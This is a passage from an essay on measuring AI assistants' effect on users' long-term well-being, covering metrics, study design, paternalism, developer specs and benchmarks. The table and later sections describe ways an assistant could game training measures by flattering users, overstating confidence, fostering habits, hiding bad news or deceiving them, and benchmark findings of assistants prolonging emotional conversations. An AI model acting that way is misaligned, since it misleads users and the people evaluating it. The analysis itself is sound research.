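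| How soon is it available? | At once | At once | After weeks or months | Each report at once, but a total only after weeks |
| What does it cost? | Almost nothing from usage records, more if researchers pay people to give the assistant up | Almost nothing | Repeated contact with users, and some of their privacy | Several interruptions a day, and payments to participants |
| How could an assistant trained on it raise the score without helping? | By forming habits, or making it hard to switch | By flattering users, or sounding surer than it should | By persuading users that it helped, or making the alternatives look worse | By cheering users up and keeping bad news from them |

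The quick measures are also much easier to train on. Suppose Mira has 40 conversations with her assistant, each with ten replies, before a survey asks whether she is glad she used it. Her single answer has to be divided among 400 replies, and nobody can tell which of them influenced it. But ratings of single replies would never reveal a problem that builds up over many replies. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking an assistant for reassurance about another person's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is harmless once, but weeks of such replies can delay an honest look at the situation.

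They suggest three kinds of training signal aimed at longer-term benefit, each requiring more resources than the last. Developers could score single replies for habits that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty instead of settling the matter too early. They could train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. Or they could compare whole series of conversations and favour the ones that ended in less regret. Scoring single replies takes the fewest resources, but the scores are still a stand-in for benefit, so researchers would have to check them against what later happens to users.

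### Two assistants compared

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to assistant A, assistant B or neither, and measure mood after each session. Compared with people who have neither, A's users feel 4 points better after the first session, but this gain falls by 0.2 points with every session after that. B's users feel 1.5 points better every time. If the lift lasts equally long with both assistants, we can add up the gains over n sessions:

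A's total = 4n − 0.1n(n − 1)

B's total = 1.5n

| Sessions | A's total gain | B's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 | 15 |
| 20 | 42 | 30 |
| 26 | 39 | 39 |
| 40 | 4 | 60 |

A four-week trial with a session every weekday would stop after 20 sessions, when A's total peaks. B gives the larger gain per session from the fourteenth session on, but the totals don't show this because of A's early lead. From the twenty-second session on, A's users feel worse after each session than they would have without an assistant.

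The last row assumes that A's gain keeps falling in a straight line, which a 20-session trial couldn't show. If the gain levelled off at 1 point, A would still lead by 64 to 60 after 40 sessions, and B would catch up only after 48. The two paths differ by less than a point in any of the first 20 sessions, so they would be hard to tell apart with ordinary mood ratings. A hedonist choosing between the assistants therefore needs the longer trial.

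The researchers later ask 100 users of each assistant whether they are glad they used it. Sixty reply about A, and 36 of them are glad (60%). Eighty reply about B, and 52 are glad (65%). We don't know what the others would have answered. Depending on how many of them were glad, the total could be anywhere from 36 to 76 for A and from 52 to 72 for B, so either assistant could be ahead. A's true figure may be lower than 60% because people who had given up on it ignored the survey, or higher because people were too busy with something A had helped them start. Even if everyone had replied, chance alone could shift the difference between groups of this size by about 14 points either way.

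### Collecting every measure from the same people

Most existing studies collect only some of these measures, so when their results differ we can't tell whether the cause is the measure, the assistant or the people. A better study would randomly assign people to use assistant A, assistant B or no assistant until the study ends, and collect every measure from all of them. The chance of being assigned no assistant will deter people who depend on one for work, so the researchers should record who declines and why.

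The study would need a manageable number of people, about 1,570 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average mood of 0.1 standard deviations. If the researchers also measure mood for a week beforehand, and those ratings correlate at 0.7 with the later ones, about 800 in each group would be enough. During that week, participants would also write down their aims and what they would do without an assistant.

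The main period should last at least eight weeks, which is 40 weekday sessions. Participants would use the ordinary rating buttons and report their mood both after sessions and at random times of day, to show how long any improvement in mood lasts. To reach participants when help succeeds or fails, the researchers could add the email-triggered follow-ups that Gebreegziabher and colleagues designed. Their browser extension keeps browsing records on the user's own computer and, with the user's permission, shares only those from between the conversation and the email. But the email doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. The follow-ups would also bias a comparison if A persuaded more people than B to book trips, because more of A's users would get them. Everyone therefore also needs the same survey on fixed dates, perhaps at six weeks and six months.

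After the six-month survey, those who used A or B would try the other assistant for two weeks, so that they had experience of both, and then pick one to keep free for a year. A random quarter of each group would receive no prompts and answer only the fixed surveys, to show whether frequent prompting changes people's answers.

The measures might then disagree in several ways:

| Pattern | What it would suggest | How to check |
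|---|---|---|
| Users rate A higher at the time but are gladder of B later | A's answers sound better than they are, as in the hindsight study of shopping assistants | Compare what actually happened to each group |
| People choose A but feel better with B | They want something besides a pleasant mood, or A has become a habit | Ask what they use A for, and offer the choice again after a month without it |
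| People feel better with A but are gladder of B | B helps with things they care about more, or has changed what they care about | Judge both by the aims people wrote down at the start |
| Most users are glad, but they feel no better than people without an assistant | Users are loyal or expected to benefit, or the benefit is one they don't feel | See whether they made more progress on those aims |
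| Ratings, choices, gladness and mood all favour A, but A's users make less progress | They don't know what they have missed | Tell them, and ask again |

The last pattern is possible because people can't compare themselves with the group they weren't in, as in the trial of AI-written goals.

These checks can show that some disagreements come from ignorance or habit, but others might remain. Suppose users have tried both assistants, know that A leaves them in a worse mood, have gone without it for a month, and still choose it. A better study wouldn't settle whether A is good for them, because the desire account and the experience account imply different answers from the same facts.

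### Which measure should decide

One policy is to defer to users' choices and keep offering A. Users know what they use it for, and may care more about finishing a dissertation than about their mood while writing it. This policy also gives the company the least say over how people live. But a choice can reflect the user's situation as much as the product. A student might stick with A only because everyone else on the course has it, and a company that always defers to choices has no reason to check whether this is happening.

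People know more later, which is a reason to defer to their later judgement, but the assistant may have shaped that judgement in the meantime. The company would also have to pick a date, and Mira's judgement at six weeks might differ from her judgement after a year.

A company could instead protect how people feel. If this means making users' mood as good as possible, the assistant should avoid telling Mira that her draft sounds cold, although she would want to know. It is easier to defend a minimum standard, under which the company does not release a version of the assistant that makes people feel clearly worse for weeks. Desire theorists could often support this standard, since miserable people usually want the misery to stop. The standard would still need an exception for users who knowingly accept a few hard weeks, as the woman with the doctorate accepted four hard years.

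The most cautious policy is to release a new version only if it scores better on every measure. A version that passes is probably better whichever theory of welfare is true. Few tricks would raise every score, but deception might. A user who wrongly believes that the assistant has solved a problem could choose it, rate it highly, feel better and be glad months later that they used it.

Requiring agreement would also block many real improvements. Suppose a new version is better on four measures, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting this. If the tests are independent, the version will pass all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If the company instead required only that no measure get significantly worse, a version exactly as good as the old one would fail about 10% of the time by chance. Either rule favours the existing assistant, which may never have passed such a test.

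### The charge of paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. If a company withdraws A because it lowers users' mood, those who want A can object that the company has replaced their judgement with its theory of welfare. The objection is stronger when the decision affects hundreds of millions of people who disagree about what makes a life go well. Anderson and colleagues accept that training assistants for long-term well-being could impose contested values, and that a coaching manner can become coercive.

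They reply that it should be optional. They propose that companies offer at least one widely available mode that they train and test for long-term well-being, alongside the usual assistant. Users would choose among roles, such as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. When the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. The concierge would write Mira's letter, while the coach might first ask whether her brother would rather have a clumsy letter in her own words.

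This answers much of the objection, because a coach that Mira can dismiss doesn't take the decision away from her. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and want someone to audit those too. A mode called "well-being" also makes the ordinary mode sound unhealthy.

Defenders of well-being measures can add that companies have to train assistants on something, and that immediate ratings are no more neutral, since they favour the side of a person that likes the answer now. They are right that users are influenced even if a company does nothing, but some uses of a measure interfere more than others. Publishing the finding that A lowers people's mood gives them a reason to reconsider, making B the default nudges them, and withdrawing A overrules them. A company could measure everything in the table and still leave the decision to its users.

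Even if the mode is optional, someone who chooses the coach in January may want the concierge by March, and the company then has to decide which choice to respect.

### What developers say they aim for

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains a rule for a small case of this kind. The example in thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* is a user who has told the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse. If the user later asks for a lava cake, the assistant should check first. If the user asks for one "even though I told you not to", it should place the order. The rule gives priority to what the person wants now, as the concurrence requirement does, but makes them notice that they are changing their mind. thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, and someone trying to stop gambling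 would probably agree.

The current version of the Model Spec dates from October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. thezvi quotes a passage, close to Mira's situation, that warns against optimising for immediate approval and notes that a user might on reflection regret sending an angry email. The assistant can raise this possibility, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision "as a decision the user has already made".

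An assistant can reasonably use later endorsement by predicting when a person will regret a choice, warning them, and letting them decide. This works only if the predictions are good and the warnings are rare, because people would soon start clicking past a warning that appeared before every email.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic dated January 2026, says Claude should attend to what users immediately want, the goals behind their requests, and their right to decide matters within their own lives. Claude should also give weight to their long-term flourishing, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Reliance is acceptable in forms the person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. Anthropic also wants people to leave conversations feeling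 better off, and to return as they would to a trusted friend, because the conversations add something to their lives and not because they feel compelled to.

These aims draw on every measure in the table. Feeling better off is close to experienced welfare, and endorsing one's reliance after reflection resembles an informed desire or Sumner's informed endorsement. The remark about compulsion allows for people wanting an assistant more while liking it less. Anthropic asks Claude to balance such considerations using judgement instead of a formula, which makes sense in a conversation, where the details matter. But two researchers could agree that Claude should meet all these aims and still disagree about which of two versions meets them better, because the aims can conflict and have no fixed weights.

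OpenAI has offered a simpler test, asking whether people return to ChatGPT and feel that they are making progress (The Decoder, *OpenAI says it doesn't want ChatGPT to become a social media time sink*, August 2025). This test combines choice with a kind of endorsement, and improves on counting hours of use. But people can still return out of habit and feel that they are making progress when they aren't.

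Stated aims are not evidence of how models behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated guidelines.

### Benchmarks and well-being questionnaires

Outsiders have begun to test that behaviour. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 809 metrics. Each is for one behaviour, such as recommending professional help or making a value judgement on the user's behalf, which is classed as beneficial or harmful. For each metric, a language model plays a user in six scenarios, three as a teenager and three as an adult, and steers the conversation towards a hidden goal that puts the assistant under pressure. Another model then judges whether the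 behaviour occurred. With ten assistants, this makes 809 × 6 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

The assistants showed the beneficial behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting users' learning, often doing a student's analysis for them. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time. Some failures appeared only in long conversations. For example, one assistant gave a balanced way to think about a job offer but, when pressed for an answer, told the user to turn it down.

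These figures don't show how often bad behaviour happens in ordinary use, because the simulated users push for it. The classification also depends on debatable judgements. The majority verdict of outside experts matched the automated judge's in 83% of cases, but the experts agreed with one another much less on some metrics than on others. MIT Media Lab leaves readers to weigh the areas themselves. It calls the metrics behavioural proxies, so passing a test of support for autonomy doesn't show that anyone became more autonomous.

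How a benchmark defines support strongly affects which responses it rewards. In an earlier benchmark, *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on six kinds of support for human agency, meaning a person's capacity to shape their own future. In some tests, users had very unusual values, such as preferring palindromic numbers to money, and a model lost marks for steering them towards the money. In others, a user under stress asked the model to make an important decision for them, and the model lost marks for making it.

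So users can have eccentric desires, but they can't leave the decision to the model. A desire theorist might defend this combination, because the model knows little about the user's life and could easily choose something that frustrates their other desires. But wanting to be relieved of a decision is also a real desire, and a tired person may have good reasons for it. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users could prefer assistants that score lower. For instance, an experienced user may want an immediate best guess where the benchmark rewards a clarifying question. The models they tested are now old, but benchmark designers still have to decide what to reward.

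Anderson and colleagues would add tests of whether an assistant can comfort someone without endorsing their account of events. They want companies to repeat these tests after each major update and compare which groups of users an assistant tends to affirm or challenge. For studies of real users, they recommend well-tested questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers several aspects of flourishing. These suit long studies better than single conversations. Help with one letter would hardly change how Mira rates her whole life, even if it saved her relationship with her brother. Questions about the outcome she cared about would be more likely to detect this benefit, and Anderson and colleagues recommend asking those too.

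Benchmarks are much quicker than any of this, since a company can run thousands of simulated conversations before release. To find out whether the scores predict benefit, researchers would have to compare them with results from real users of many different assistants. With only the ten assistants that ImpactBench covers, the correlation between scores and users' later well-being would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A trial with 800 people per assistant would need 8,000 participants, about four times as many as Kirk and colleagues' month-long study.
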